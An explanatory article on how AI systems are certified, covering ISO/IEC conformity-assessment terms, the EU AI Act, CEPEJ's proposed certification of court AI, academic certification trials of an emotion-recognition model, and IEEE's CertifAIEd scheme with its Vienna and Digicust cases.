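# Certification of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems: Who Certifies, How Often, and How It Differs from Conformity Assessment

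## What does it mean to certify an AI system?

Certification of an AI system is a written statement, from a body independent of both the maker and the buyer, that the system meets requirements fixed in advance. People also use the word when the requirements apply to the organisation behind the system or the people who build it. Certification is much older in other fields, such as electrical safety and factory quality control, and AI schemes take most of their institutions and vocabulary from them. The vocabulary causes much confusion, partly because European Union law defines one of its central terms differently.

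### The vocabulary, by way of a kettle

The usual reference for these terms is ISO/IEC 17000, a short standard of definitions published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its second edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, process, claim, person or organisation. The requirements can be detailed or general, as long as someone has stated them, and the result can be negative. Testing, inspection, audit and certification are all forms of conformity assessment, but of these only certification ends with an independent body vouching for the result.

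In first-party assessment, a manufacturer vouches for its own product. For example, Ultimate Products' *EC Declaration of Conformity* for a Salter digital kettle lists the EU directives that the kettle meets and the technical standards behind that claim, and the manufacturer takes sole responsibility for the statement. ISO/IEC call such a statement a declaration. According to DGUV's *CE marking in accordance with the Low Voltage Directive*, guidance from the German accident insurers' association on an earlier version of the directive, electrical equipment has no mandatory certification procedure, so no outside body has to assess it. The manufacturer compiles the technical documents itself and applies the CE mark, the sign of compliance with EU product law.

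A hotel chain that tests a few samples before ordering ten thousand kettles is doing second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC also count assessments by consumer organisations and some regulators as second-party, because they represent users. Third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product. A maker can go to such a body voluntarily, for instance to obtain the German GS safety mark. But an outside consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party assessment.

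An assessor examines the kettle and reports the findings. The certifier reviews the report, decides whether the evidence demonstrates that the kettle meets the requirements, and issues the certificate if it does. One organisation may do both jobs. The assessor and certifier follow a scheme, the published rules that set which products qualify, what requirements they must meet and how to examine them. The scheme owner writes and maintains those rules, and may be a government authority, a trade association or the certifier itself. The certifier may later repeat some of the checks, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Certification gives the buyer an assurance, but ISO/IEC note that this assurance by itself provides no contractual or legal guarantee.

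Accreditation is meant to show buyers whether a certifier is any good. An authoritative body examines the certifier and formally recognises it as competent and impartial. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, calls certifiers "the checkers" and says its own role is to check them. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO advises firms that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone. Separate certifiers issue certificates against those standards, so the common phrase "certified by ISO" is always wrong.

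Not everyone follows this usage. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the first AI schemes and proposals, includes "self-certification", in which the maker certifies its own system, though it warns of the conflict of interest. In ISO/IEC terms, self-certification is a contradiction, and a table on the Standards Portal of ANSI, the US standards body, marks both first-party and second-party certification "N/A". The stricter usage seems better here, since a certificate matters to a buyer mainly because someone other than the seller vouches for the system.

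### Two senses of "conformity assessment"

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, certification is a kind of conformity assessment. The question "certification or conformity assessment?" makes sense only because the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, gives conformity assessment a narrower meaning. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. High-risk systems are a legal category that includes many tools for screening job applicants. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

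The legal definition covers a narrower subject than the ISO/IEC one, but it does not require an outside assessor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) covers two routes, internal assessment and third-party assessment. On the internal route, the provider (the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name) checks its own work. In ISO/IEC terms the result is a declaration, like the kettle's. On the third-party route, a notified body (an outside organisation designated by a member state) does the assessment, and its written approval would count as certification under ISO/IEC 17000. The contrast between "certification" and "conformity assessment" therefore holds for the internal route but largely disappears for the third-party route, where the main remaining difference is that the law requires the assessment.

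The Act's wording adds to the confusion. Its definition of a conformity assessment body covers third-party activities "including testing, certification and inspection", which is the broad ISO/IEC family. But its definition of a substantial modification refers to an initial assessment "carried out by the provider". Such a modification is roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or purpose. It is simplest to call the AI Act's procedure *legal* conformity assessment and keep the bare term for the ISO/IEC sense. The CE mark can cause similar confusion. Cihon and colleagues list it as an example of certification, which fits their wider definition, but the mark on the kettle is based on the manufacturer's own declaration.

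### A system, an organisation or a person

A company's "AI certification" may cover any of three things: a particular AI system, often for a particular use; the company's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which it governs its AI work; or members of staff who took a course or an exam. Of the seven programmes and proposals that Cihon and colleagues reviewed, four covered systems, two covered individuals and two covered organisations. One of them, an Australian proposal, would have certified both systems and the firms that made them. A single brand can also include more than one kind of certification. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, offers a CertifAIEd certification for professionals, who take an exam, and another for products, which authorised assessors evaluate against ethical criteria.

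These certificates rest on different evidence. An auditor of a management system checks whether the organisation has suitable procedures and follows them. A firm could follow its procedures and still release a hiring tool that discriminates, and the lack of a certificate does not show that a firm's tools are bad. A personal certificate is even less direct evidence about the product. Cihon and colleagues rate such certificates low on accuracy because methods in fairness and safety change quickly and a holder's knowledge goes out of date. They also rate them low on their power to bring about ethical AI, since a trained individual does not guarantee a sound system.

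A certificate for a company's AI management system can easily be mistaken for a certificate for its AI model. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. The headline was "Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI". The announcement is accurate. It identifies "our AI management system" as what was certified and names both the certifier, Schellman Compliance, and the body that accredited it, the ANSI National Accreditation Board. But "certification for responsible AI" could equally describe a staff qualification or a test that a model had passed. That August, a vendor's blog treated it as a test of the model, under the headline *Claude & Co. Secure ISO Certificate* (2025). A customer who chose Claude because of that headline would be relying on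 an assessment of the model that the certificate does not include.

Salesforce, the business-software company, announced its certification more loosely, as "ISO 42001 accreditation for Agentforce, Einstein (AI Platform) and Slack AI". "Accreditation" is the wrong word because it applies to certifiers, and the list of products makes a management-system certificate look like three product certificates. Salesforce may have meant only that the certified management system covers the work on those products, but a buyer cannot tell that from the sentence. ISO told firms years ago, in a leaflet on its quality and environmental management standards, not to call themselves "accredited", not to display the certification marks on products or packaging, and not to give the impression in any context that their certificates were product certifications.

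### Why anyone wants a certificate

The usual argument for certificates starts from a problem the economist George Akerlof described in 1970, in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, but the same reasoning applies to tools for screening job applications. In an invented example, half the tools are good and worth 100 to a buyer, half are bad and worth 40, and all are sold with the same claims about fairness and accuracy. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value of 70. If a good tool costs 80 to make, its maker loses money on every sale and either leaves the market or stops spending on quality. Buyers then come to expect a bad tool, and the price drops to 40.

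A certificate can prevent this if good tools get it and bad ones do not. If it costs 10, the maker of a good tool now spends 90 in all and can charge up to 100, so good tools stay on sale. If bad tools can get the certificate just as easily, it carries no information and buyers go back to paying for average quality. The argument assumes that the certifier is accurate, but gives no reason to think that any actual certifier is.

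Cihon and colleagues were early in applying this reasoning to AI. They say buyers have difficulty choosing a good supplier and then finding out whether it keeps to what it agreed. They also sort a system's hidden qualities by how hard they are to detect. "Credence attributes", such as bias, show up only over many observations. A single rejected applicant cannot detect bias, nor can an employer with a handful of vacancies, but a certifier with results from thousands of applications might. "Potemkin attributes", named after the sham villages of Russian legend, cannot be detected from outside even over many observations. For example, a certifier needs access to inside information to learn how thoroughly a developer tested its system before release. A certificate adds little where buyers can judge for themselves, for instance whether a tool is quick and easy to use.

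Developers could instead publish what they know about their systems. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) invoke Akerlof and explain why they expect disclosure to fall short. A firm that documents its system's weaknesses exposes them to regulators, litigants and competitors, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that risk. Disclosures also earn limited trust because nobody has verified them. The argument is persuasive, but the paper advocates a new form of certification, and its market evidence is thinner than its theory. In one survey it cites, of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likelier to succeed financially, while only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. That suggests investors cannot assess something they say they value. The survey provides no evidence on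 whether purchasing departments would pay more for a certified system.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also presents assurance as a way to raise confidence in AI and increase its adoption. It uses "assurance" to cover ways of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. It puts the UK assurance market at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market, which means that much of the assurance does not come from independent bodies.

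### What "ethical" and "trustworthy" stand for

On a certificate, "ethical" means that a system meets the scheme owner's requirements. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme covers four areas, which are transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Other people would want to add the system's energy use or the pay of the workers who label its data. A system for monitoring warehouse staff might do well in all four areas, and people could still reasonably dispute whether an employer should use it at all.

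"Trustworthy" is vaguer. Article 1 of the AI Act lists promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes, but the word is not among the 68 terms defined in Article 3. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose more exact definitions, using "responsible" for the process by which a firm builds and runs a system, and "trustworthy" for good real-world outcomes that outsiders can verify. By these definitions, a management-system certificate is evidence of responsible AI but doesn't show whether any system is trustworthy. The distinction is useful, but scheme owners do not observe it. IEEE, for example, advertises a single mark of "ethical and trustworthy AI" and explains both adjectives by the same four headings.

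Whichever term a scheme owner uses, someone has to turn it into requirements that an assessor can check. For kettles, engineers did this long ago, and the manufacturer's declaration cites their standards by number. ISO/IEC also allow for requirements so general that an inspector has to rely on professional judgement. Many requirements for "transparency" or "accountability" are still that general, so two competent assessors could examine the same AI system and disagree about whether it passes.

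## How could an independent expert group certify an AI system?

The most detailed public answer concerns AI used in courts. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) is part of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. In December 2018, CEPEJ adopted an ethical charter for AI in judicial systems with five principles: respect for fundamental rights; non-discrimination; quality and security of data; transparency, impartiality and fairness; and "under user control". These principles are as general as those behind any ethics mark. Two years later, CEPEJ adopted a feasibility study on certifying court software against them. The study, *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services* (Quiniou, 2020), sets out what an assessor would check, who could do the assessing and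 who might be responsible for mistakes.

Matthieu Quiniou, a Paris barrister and university lecturer, did not expect industry to write such a scheme. He said the committees that write digital standards are mostly people from start-ups, consultancies and large companies, with very few lawyers or academics, and that they generally work on areas that look profitable. He put the legal market at barely more than 1% of world output. Yet court software ranges from case-law search engines to experimental tools that help judges set damages or sentences. CEPEJ's working group wanted the study to focus on predictive tools, which it thought affected people's rights most.

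The difficulty of certifying a tool depends on how it works. Symbolic systems follow rules and decision trees written by a designer, so an assessor can read them and find a discriminatory criterion. Connectionist systems, such as neural networks, learn patterns from data, and an assessor can't tell why they gave a particular answer just by reading them. Quiniou considered symbolic systems fairly straightforward to certify, and proposed examining the learning method, data and results of connectionist ones.

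### From principles to checks

Non-discrimination produces the most concrete check. The assessor runs a case through the tool, changes one detail that might reveal something sensitive about a party, runs it again and compares the outputs. Quiniou lists surname, home address, income, family situation and registered capital as details to vary, one per test. Suppose, in an invented example, that a tool suggests damages in injury cases. An assessor takes 500 old files and changes only the claimant's surname in each. If the suggested sums shift, the surname must be responsible, because nothing else changed. (A tool that gives slightly different answers each time would need repeated runs, to separate the effect of the name from chance.)

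Because the test changes one detail at a time, it can miss a system that infers a person's origin from several details together. Quiniou recognises this danger when he warns about cross-referencing. He also sets no threshold for failure. A 1% difference in damages might be noise or unlawful, and a certification scheme would need a threshold to distinguish the two. Some differences are also justified. Quiniou points out that health information may reduce a defendant's responsibility, so deleting it could harm the defendant.

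To protect privacy, the assessor would also inspect the data sets to confirm that they don't name the parties or their lawyers. Data for predictive tools should leave out the judge's name and the court's location too, so that litigants cannot use the tools to find the court where they are most likely to win. To test a search engine for judges, the assessor would enter the same query from accounts with different search histories to see whether the engine profiles its users, and would check whether the results follow the sorting criterion shown on the screen.

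For security, Quiniou proposed requiring applicants to be certified already to ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. That saves work, but the court certificate would then be only as reliable as the security certificate.

Transparency raises a harder commercial problem, because applicants would have to either publish their source code or hand all of it over in confidence, to the committee awarding the certificate or to an "AI officer" who watches over the system. Quiniou thought companies with the most advanced algorithms might refuse to do this if certification were voluntary, even though a certificate would reassure their customers. A compulsory scheme could require access while protecting trade secrets. He also wanted software that public authorities develop themselves to be open source. Even with full access to the code, experts could not always explain a neural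 network's decisions.

The checks for user control are simpler. A defendant should see a banner disclosing the use of AI, have to click it before continuing, and find a way to opt out. The assessor then follows an opt-out through the system to confirm that the case reaches an ordinary court. This is a good check because it tests what happens in practice as well as what the provider has written.

For the principle of fundamental rights, Quiniou's table of criteria includes "No human rights violation", and the evidence for it is a report from the applicant. For a symbolic system, the report presents the decision trees and explains how they take rights into account, while for a connectionist system it covers the training data and methods. Quiniou's design depends more on the applicant's own account here than anywhere else, and a developer could write a persuasive report about a bad tool. Quiniou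 thought this principle was the most complex to turn into a certification scheme.

### Who would assess, and who would decide

Quiniou compares five arrangements. He calls the company that offers the software its "publisher", which is roughly the provider in the EU's vocabulary.

| Who assesses | Advantages | Costs and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher itself | Encourages accountability and constant vigilance | Insufficient for court software, especially learning systems; hard to reconcile with compulsory certification |
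| CEPEJ or a linked institute | Stays close to the charter; CEPEJ selects and vets the assessors and can manage lobbying; more legitimacy for a compulsory scheme | Higher running costs, which application fees could cover |
| Approved outside bodies | Experience, a quicker start and economies of scale | A voluntary certificate may carry less prestige if CEPEJ delegates everything |
| Automated monitoring software | Checks compliance continuously and takes work off AI officers | Costs money to develop and maintain, and needs a long time to prove itself |
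| A mixture | Gives each task to whoever suits it best | The monitoring software can come only at a later stage |

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the publisher's own assessment could lead only to a declaration. In the mixed arrangement, which seems the most workable of the five, Quiniou starts with an impact assessment written by the publisher. Approved bodies would check technical matters such as information security, while CEPEJ or a partner organisation would concentrate on human rights and discrimination. After certification, an AI officer would do part of the monitoring, with software helping later. One weakness is that the publisher appoints this officer, who would be monitoring their own employer's product.

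The design also includes a multidisciplinary expert group of legal professionals and academics from fields such as law, computing, mathematics, economics and sociology. Quiniou derived the idea from the charter's call for people from several disciplines to help create AI models. The group would give developers scientific support and guidance but would not issue the certificates. It would help particularly in a "sandbox", a controlled setting where developers try out a product before releasing it.

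An independent expert group could certify AI systems through a certification department with four sections. Quiniou borrowed the structure from the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines and HealthCare, another Council of Europe body, which sets legally binding quality requirements for medicines. The New Dossier Evaluation Section would receive applications, appoint assessors and decide whether to award a certificate. The Certification Support Section would run the sandboxes and help applicants draft their impact assessments. The Inspection Section would monitor certified systems and could suspend or withdraw certificates. The Research, Development and Training Section would build the monitoring software and train judges and AI officers.

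It makes sense to separate support from evaluation, because someone who helped write an application is badly placed to judge it. It is less clear whether two sections of one department are separate enough. The model was also much larger than anything CEPEJ could start with. The medicines directorate employed about 400 people, while Quiniou's preparatory team had four or five: a coordinator with one or two assistants, a magistrate or legal academic, and a standardisation engineer.

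He discusses liability in less detail. He suggests that certification might partly relieve a company of liability if it acted in good faith and certified AI caused damage. This would give companies a strong reason to apply, but someone else would have to bear the loss. He says CEPEJ would have an "institutional and moral responsibility" if it certified a flawed platform, and a separate responsibility if it refused a certificate. Using approved bodies for the technical checks would limit its direct exposure.

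If the monitoring software malfunctioned, a platform could look compliant and keep its certificate after it had stopped meeting the requirements. Judges would go on using the platform, and their decisions would then be open to challenge. CEPEJ's working group thought the liability questions were not particularly specific to court AI. That may be right, but Quiniou does not settle who would compensate a defendant imprisoned partly because of a faulty certified tool.

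### What a lasting certificate can cover

Quiniou argues that a lasting certificate for a learning system can cover only the elements that stay fixed, such as the data sources and, for systems that learn from labelled examples, the initial learning model. If an assessor tests a system in March and it has learned from thousands of new cases by September, the March results no longer describe the system named on the certificate.

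Everything else therefore needs continual checking. Quiniou suggests two methods, which a scheme could combine. The first is an AI officer who monitors the system, much as a data protection officer monitors the use of personal data. The officer would be compulsory for systems that learn without labelled examples, and for others when nobody can adequately explain their results. The second is a symbolic program that checks whether the learning system still meets the criteria for its certificate. This program would follow fixed rules, so people could read it and it would not drift along with the system it monitors.

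The argument is sound for systems that keep learning in use, but Quiniou applies it to connectionist AI in general. Many developers train a neural network, freeze it and later replace it with a new version. A certificate could cover an entire frozen version until the developer replaces it. The system would still need checks, because its advice can become wrong even if the system itself doesn't change. For example, a tool trained on last year's judgments may give bad advice after a supreme court changes the law.

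### Why CEPEJ gave up the full label

For a few months CEPEJ seemed likely to go ahead with certification. According to its *Meeting Report* (2021), its working group on the quality of justice met in February 2021 and compared certification with two gentler options: publicizing the charter more widely and providing technical guidelines for developers. The group found both useful but "not sufficient" to get the charter applied in practice, and chose to concentrate on certification.

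The plan was to start with a label whose criteria could be checked from a product's interface or from the owner's statements and reports. This would need little money and few staff. After a trial period, the label might grow into an advanced certificate with more complex criteria, for which CEPEJ would have to hire standardisation and IT engineers. The first stage would therefore have left out the most demanding checks in Quiniou's design, such as reading the source code.

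In June 2021, after discussing the draft AI Act with partners including the European Commission, CEPEJ postponed its decision on the plan. In December it adopted a revised roadmap and recommended other measures "instead of further pursuing a fully-fledged labelling initiative" (CEPEJ, 2021). The draft EU law would make certification procedures compulsory for high-risk AI, including AI used in justice, and would place the main responsibility on developers, users and national regulators. The Council of Europe was also exploring its own binding instrument. Given these developments, CEPEJ doubted the "added value and sustainability" of an independent label.

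These are reasonable grounds for a small organisation, but they do not show that the label was a bad idea. The overlap with EU law was only partial, because legal conformity assessment does not always involve an outside body and many Council of Europe members are not in the EU. CEPEJ's final position was also much closer to the guidelines that its working group had found insufficient ten months earlier. However, the roadmap still allows a program to receive a label of conformity with the charter after a thorough assessment and publication of the documentation.

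The main replacement was a questionnaire, CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023, revised June 2025). It has 29 questions. Quiniou wrote it with Alexandra Tsvetkova, a fellow member of CEPEJ's advisory board. Court and IT managers fill it in before buying or developing a system, or when updating one, and may ask a supplier to complete it as part of a tender. Some answers, such as that the system makes decisions but cannot give legal grounds for them, trigger the warning "you should reconsider deploying this AI system".

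The questionnaire keeps many of the 2020 checks in a weaker form. In Quiniou's original design, an assessor changes the surname and observes the result. In the questionnaire, an official ticks one box to report that someone has audited the system for bias and another to report that the audit included such comparisons. The options for who did the audit include an independent auditor, the court's own IT department and the supplier. In ISO/IEC terms, this is a second-party assessment when the court fills in the form and a first-party assessment when the supplier does. The questionnaire may well help a court ask better questions before signing a contract, but nobody independent of the court and the supplier vouches for the answers.

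The other replacement was a board of five experts, which CEPEJ established in June 2022 for a two-year term. The roadmap called for members from the judiciary, academia, policymaking, industry and non-governmental organisations. The board's task is to monitor new AI systems in the justice sector and advise CEPEJ on them. It may recommend that someone apply the questionnaire to a program, but it does not certify anything.

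Evidence on whether the questionnaire works is still scarce. CEPEJ's *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper by the advisory board, describes a pilot that began in September 2024 with France's Cour de cassation and its Italian, Spanish and Estonian counterparts. The board designed the questionnaire with high-risk AI in mind, but the pilot covers generally low-risk systems that transcribe hearings, remove names from judgments or assign cases to the right chamber. The paper, from January 2025, gives no results, and even good results for these systems would be little evidence that the questionnaire works for a system that recommends criminal sentences.

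The board's most visible product is a public register of AI in the justice sector. It listed 125 systems in January 2025. By 2026 it listed 176, of which 146 were in use in Council of Europe states, according to *Best practices in promoting the use of AI applications* (Radu, 2026). Anca Radu, who built the register for CEPEJ, explains that the board approves the entries and normally requires a verifiable source and at least a year of operation. The register presents facts "without endorsement", so a supplier that advertised its entry as a seal of approval would be misusing it. A mandate for CEPEJ's working group on cyberjustice and AI asks the group to turn the register into an Observatory for AI in Justice and make the best use of the board there, but it does not bring back the certificate.

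### One attempt on a real system

Because CEPEJ never launched its scheme, there is no record of an assessor applying Quiniou's checks in full. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes a comparable attempt, in which researchers in Graz, Austria, tried to certify software that recognises emotions in faces. They used a different set of criteria, the *AI Assessment Catalog* from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, which is a guide for turning abstract quality standards into concrete criteria for a particular application. The catalog works like a long questionnaire and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

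The software came from RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer. A visitor watches a film about a riot while a webcam records their face, and the story changes according to the emotion the software detects. The underlying program, EmoPy, is open source. Its neural network has only 15,640 adjustable parameters and classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

Before using the catalogue, the researchers had to collect the system's code and documentation, along with articles and a TED talk, and they treated all of it as if it were proper technical documentation. Nobody had disclosed which trained model the installation used or which emotions it recognised, so the researchers assumed a standard EmoPy network and the four emotions above.

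They then limited the assessment to the part of the system that receives a centred webcam image and returns an emotion, leaving out the film and the rest of the installation. Anyone reading a verdict needs to know this boundary, because the same network could be used in a toy or a police interview room. For that reason, the Fraunhofer catalogue requires the assessor to describe the surrounding system, and the researchers found that the model alone would not have given them enough to assess. Next, they completed a profile of the system and described its life cycle, from data collection to operation.

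The researchers then decided how much protection each dimension needed. They rated transparency and safety as low risk, since an unexplained or faulty reading would not injure a visitor. They rated the other four dimensions as medium risk. Reliability, for instance, was medium because a wrong reading spoils the experience but does no major harm. To keep the work manageable, they examined only reliability and fairness in detail and left autonomy and data protection aside.

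For each of these two dimensions, they used the catalogue to work through the risks, the objectives, the criteria for meeting those objectives and the measures already in place. They then looked for conflicts between the dimensions. Overall, the attempt to certify the system failed. They found it certifiable on reliability with improvements, since it performed well enough for its purpose but lacked complete documentation and robustness tests. It was not certifiable on fairness without significant further work, because the developers had defined neither the groups to protect nor a way to measure fairness.

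In a shorter account of the trial, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, explain that they did not calculate any fairness measure because the documentation gave them no clear criteria to apply. Their fairness verdict therefore reflects a lack of evidence that the software treated all faces equally, rather than proof that it treated some worse than others. A certifier should refuse a certificate for either reason, but a buyer would want to know which one applied.

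The researchers found the catalogue thorough but slow to use, with some nearly repeated questions and no guidance on how to answer them. Its questions cover documents and never address code directly. This makes it easier to use with a company that guards its software and avoids the dispute over source code that Quiniou expected, but the assessor has to depend on what the developer wrote down. Certifiers may have to accept this limitation. *AI Certification: Empirical Investigations into Possible Cul-De-Sacs and Ways Forward* (2025), a summary of two studies of practitioners, concludes that certification will rely mainly on analysing how developers create their systems.

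One trial cannot show how often AI systems would fail such an assessment, and this case was unusual. EmoPy's makers had never intended it for certification, and its development team had moved on. The former lead developer answered questions, but nobody could fill the gaps or fix the faults. Normally an applicant would receive a list of shortcomings, fix them and return for reassessment. The researchers also chose the system themselves and had no power to issue a certificate, and the stakes in an art installation are low. The trial does show that an assessor needs a lot of information before questions about fairness make sense.

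### The second attempt

The same team later took on the role of the missing developers. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the software, tested it, improved it and assessed it again. They treated their rebuilt starting model as equivalent to the original, but they report only about 1,700 parameters for it, so the comparison with the first trial is loose.

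Testing showed that the rebuilt model barely preferred its chosen answer to the other three, which the documents had not revealed. The model chose the right emotion about 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability across the possible answers, was 1.38. The maximum, reached when all four answers are equally likely, is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.386. An assessor who saw only the accuracy figures would have missed the model's low confidence.

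The improved model had more than 300,000 parameters and more varied training data. Its accuracy rose to 68.19%, above a minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 78.7%. The researchers count the higher confidence as an improvement, but this is only partly convincing. If the figure is an average over all the test images, the model went from underconfident to overconfident, with its confidence now about ten points higher than its accuracy.

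To assess fairness, the researchers could now compare the system's accuracy across groups, using age, race and gender labels they had generated with another program, FairFace. Accuracy differed by 3.56 percentage points between women and men and by 7.85 points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. The researchers judged both gaps acceptable and concluded that the system satisfied the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

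The researchers acknowledge that this was a self-assessment and that an independent assessor would have added further validation. The software's accuracy in reading faces was above 68% for people under 70 but only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over. The researchers could not find more training images of older people. They judged the gap tolerable because older visitors were not the installation's main audience, though they say it would have to be fixed before certification for other uses. That decision may be defensible for an art installation, but the people who made it had also built the system, which suggests why independent assessment matters.

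## Who certifies AI systems today?

An engineers' association, testing companies, governments, non-profit groups and an insurance start-up all have schemes for certifying AI. Their certificates can look alike to a buyer, but the schemes differ in who writes the criteria, examines the system and decides whether to certify it. The company that wants the certificate usually pays for it. The certificate often covers less than the announcement suggests.

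### IEEE CertifAIEd

The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the part of IEEE that writes technical standards, has been developing CertifAIEd since 2018 and owns the scheme and its criteria. IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) defines the four areas. Transparency criteria cover the values built into a design and how openly the developer discloses its choices. Accountability criteria are based on the idea that the people and organisations behind an algorithm remain responsible for its outcomes, however autonomously the system acts. Algorithmic bias criteria are meant to prevent systematic, repeatable errors that lead to unfair results. Privacy criteria protect the private life and public identity of a person, group or community.

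The assessment can use any of the four sets, depending on the product and its use, so a product does not have to meet them all. Two products can therefore carry the same mark after quite different examinations.

IEEE SA's *AI Ethics Certification* describes a four-step certification process. In the first step, enquiry, an authorised assessor meets the company, identifies the product and agrees the scope, budget and timetable. In the second, "ethical profiling", the assessor and the company agree which human values the product affects and how strongly, which determines the criteria that apply. In the third, the company collects evidence that its product meets each criterion, while the assessor explains the requirements and comments on the evidence. The company then submits a document called a Case for Ethics. Finally, an "IEEE Authorized Certifier" reviews that document and related material,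 writes a report, issues the certificate, grants the mark and adds the product to a registry.

Having a separate certifier is a safeguard, like the separation of support from evaluation in Quiniou's design. But the certifier mainly reviews a document that the company wrote with the assessor's help, and even a careful reader can miss omissions. The company also helps decide the ethical profile. Suppose a recruitment firm and its assessor agree that accountability is the main concern with a CV-screening tool. The tool could then earn the mark without meeting the bias criteria. A good certifier would question that choice, but IEEE SA does not say whether the certifier can reopen it.

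### The email sorter in Vienna

The first real-world trial of CertifAIEd ended in 2021. The applicant was Wiener Stadtwerke, a group owned by the City of Vienna that provides public transport, energy and cemeteries, and has more than 15,000 employees. Dietmar Schabus describes the trial in IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*. He works for the group as a data scientist, so he knows the process first-hand but isn't a neutral observer.

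The machine-learning system sorts customer emails for Wien Energie, the group's energy company, which receives more than 1,000 a day. Previously, someone had to skim each email and assign it to one of about 15 categories. Even at less than 30 seconds an email, this took up one person's whole working day. The group trained the system on several hundred thousand emails that staff had already sorted. The system now picks the category, but a person still reads every email and decides what to do about it.

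Wiener Stadtwerke first explained the system to a panel of five IEEE experts. The panel considered 26 ethical values, including dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination, and rated how likely the system was to undermine each one in realistic situations. The overall risk was rated low, and accountability was judged the most relevant of the four criteria sets. Because the risk was low, the company had to address only 43 of the criteria in that set. These covered technical matters, such as error analysis and reducing false positives, and organisational ones, such as whether people kept authority over the system.

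The company answered with architecture diagrams, screenshots, meeting minutes, strategy papers and organisation charts, and its Case for Ethics ran to 150 pages. According to Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022), in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* ("AI in public administration"), Wiener Stadtwerke led the description of the system and the collection of evidence, while IEEE led the risk rating, the choice of criteria and the final evaluation. This was stricter in one respect than the general process IEEE SA describes for applicants, in which the assessor and the company agree on the ethical profile.

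The experts commented on all 43 criteria, including how far they thought the system fulfilled each one, and IEEE SA confirmed that the case justified certification. Schabus's article doesn't give a pass mark, so it is unclear whether a product can fall short on some criteria and still be certified. He also doesn't mention the experts running the system on test emails. As with the Fraunhofer catalogue, the assessment seems to have depended largely on what the developer wrote down. That may be enough for a tool whose typical mistake is sending an email to the wrong team, but it would be much weaker evidence about a tool that decides who gets a job interview.

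IEEE SA announced that Vienna was the first city in the world to earn the mark, but the certificate covered one email sorter in a city-owned company. A resident who saw only the headline could easily think that IEEE had examined all of the city's use of AI. In the same announcement, Peter Weinelt, a deputy director general, said that data security and data protection had to come first, and that this was why the email sorter had undergone ethical certification. The sorter may handle personal data well, but privacy was not the main thing the panel checked, because it applied the accountability criteria rather than the privacy criteria. IEEE still uses Weinelt's quotation to promote the certification programme.

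### When a testing company decides under IEEE's scheme

IEEE owns the CertifAIEd scheme, but other organisations can issue certificates under it. In October 2024 the German testing company TÜV SÜD issued its first CertifAIEd certificate, to Digicust, an Austrian start-up that automates customs clearance. According to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024), the process took about a year and covered accountability, privacy, algorithmic bias and transparency.

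Philipp Coution, TÜV SÜD's head of AI quality, carried out the audit. Euro Security does not report whether a different person made the certification decision. Digicust's co-founder said the certificate ensured "our AI solutions are trustworthy". That claim is too broad, because IEEE issues a certificate only for the product assessed.

IEEE keeps a registry of certified products, but IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Product Certification* gives no total of certificates issued. TÜV SÜD's first certificate came almost three years after Vienna's, which suggests this part of the scheme grew slowly, though other certifiers may have issued more.

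### An "assessed" logo is not a certificate

IEEE also lets products carry an "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo. For a product to qualify, an individual assessor must pass two courses, buy a licence, carry out an assessment and submit it to a separate registry on the company's behalf. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* calls this a "basic review" and states that it does not meet the requirements for certification. It differs from certification in that no authorised certifier has reviewed the case and concluded that the product meets the criteria.

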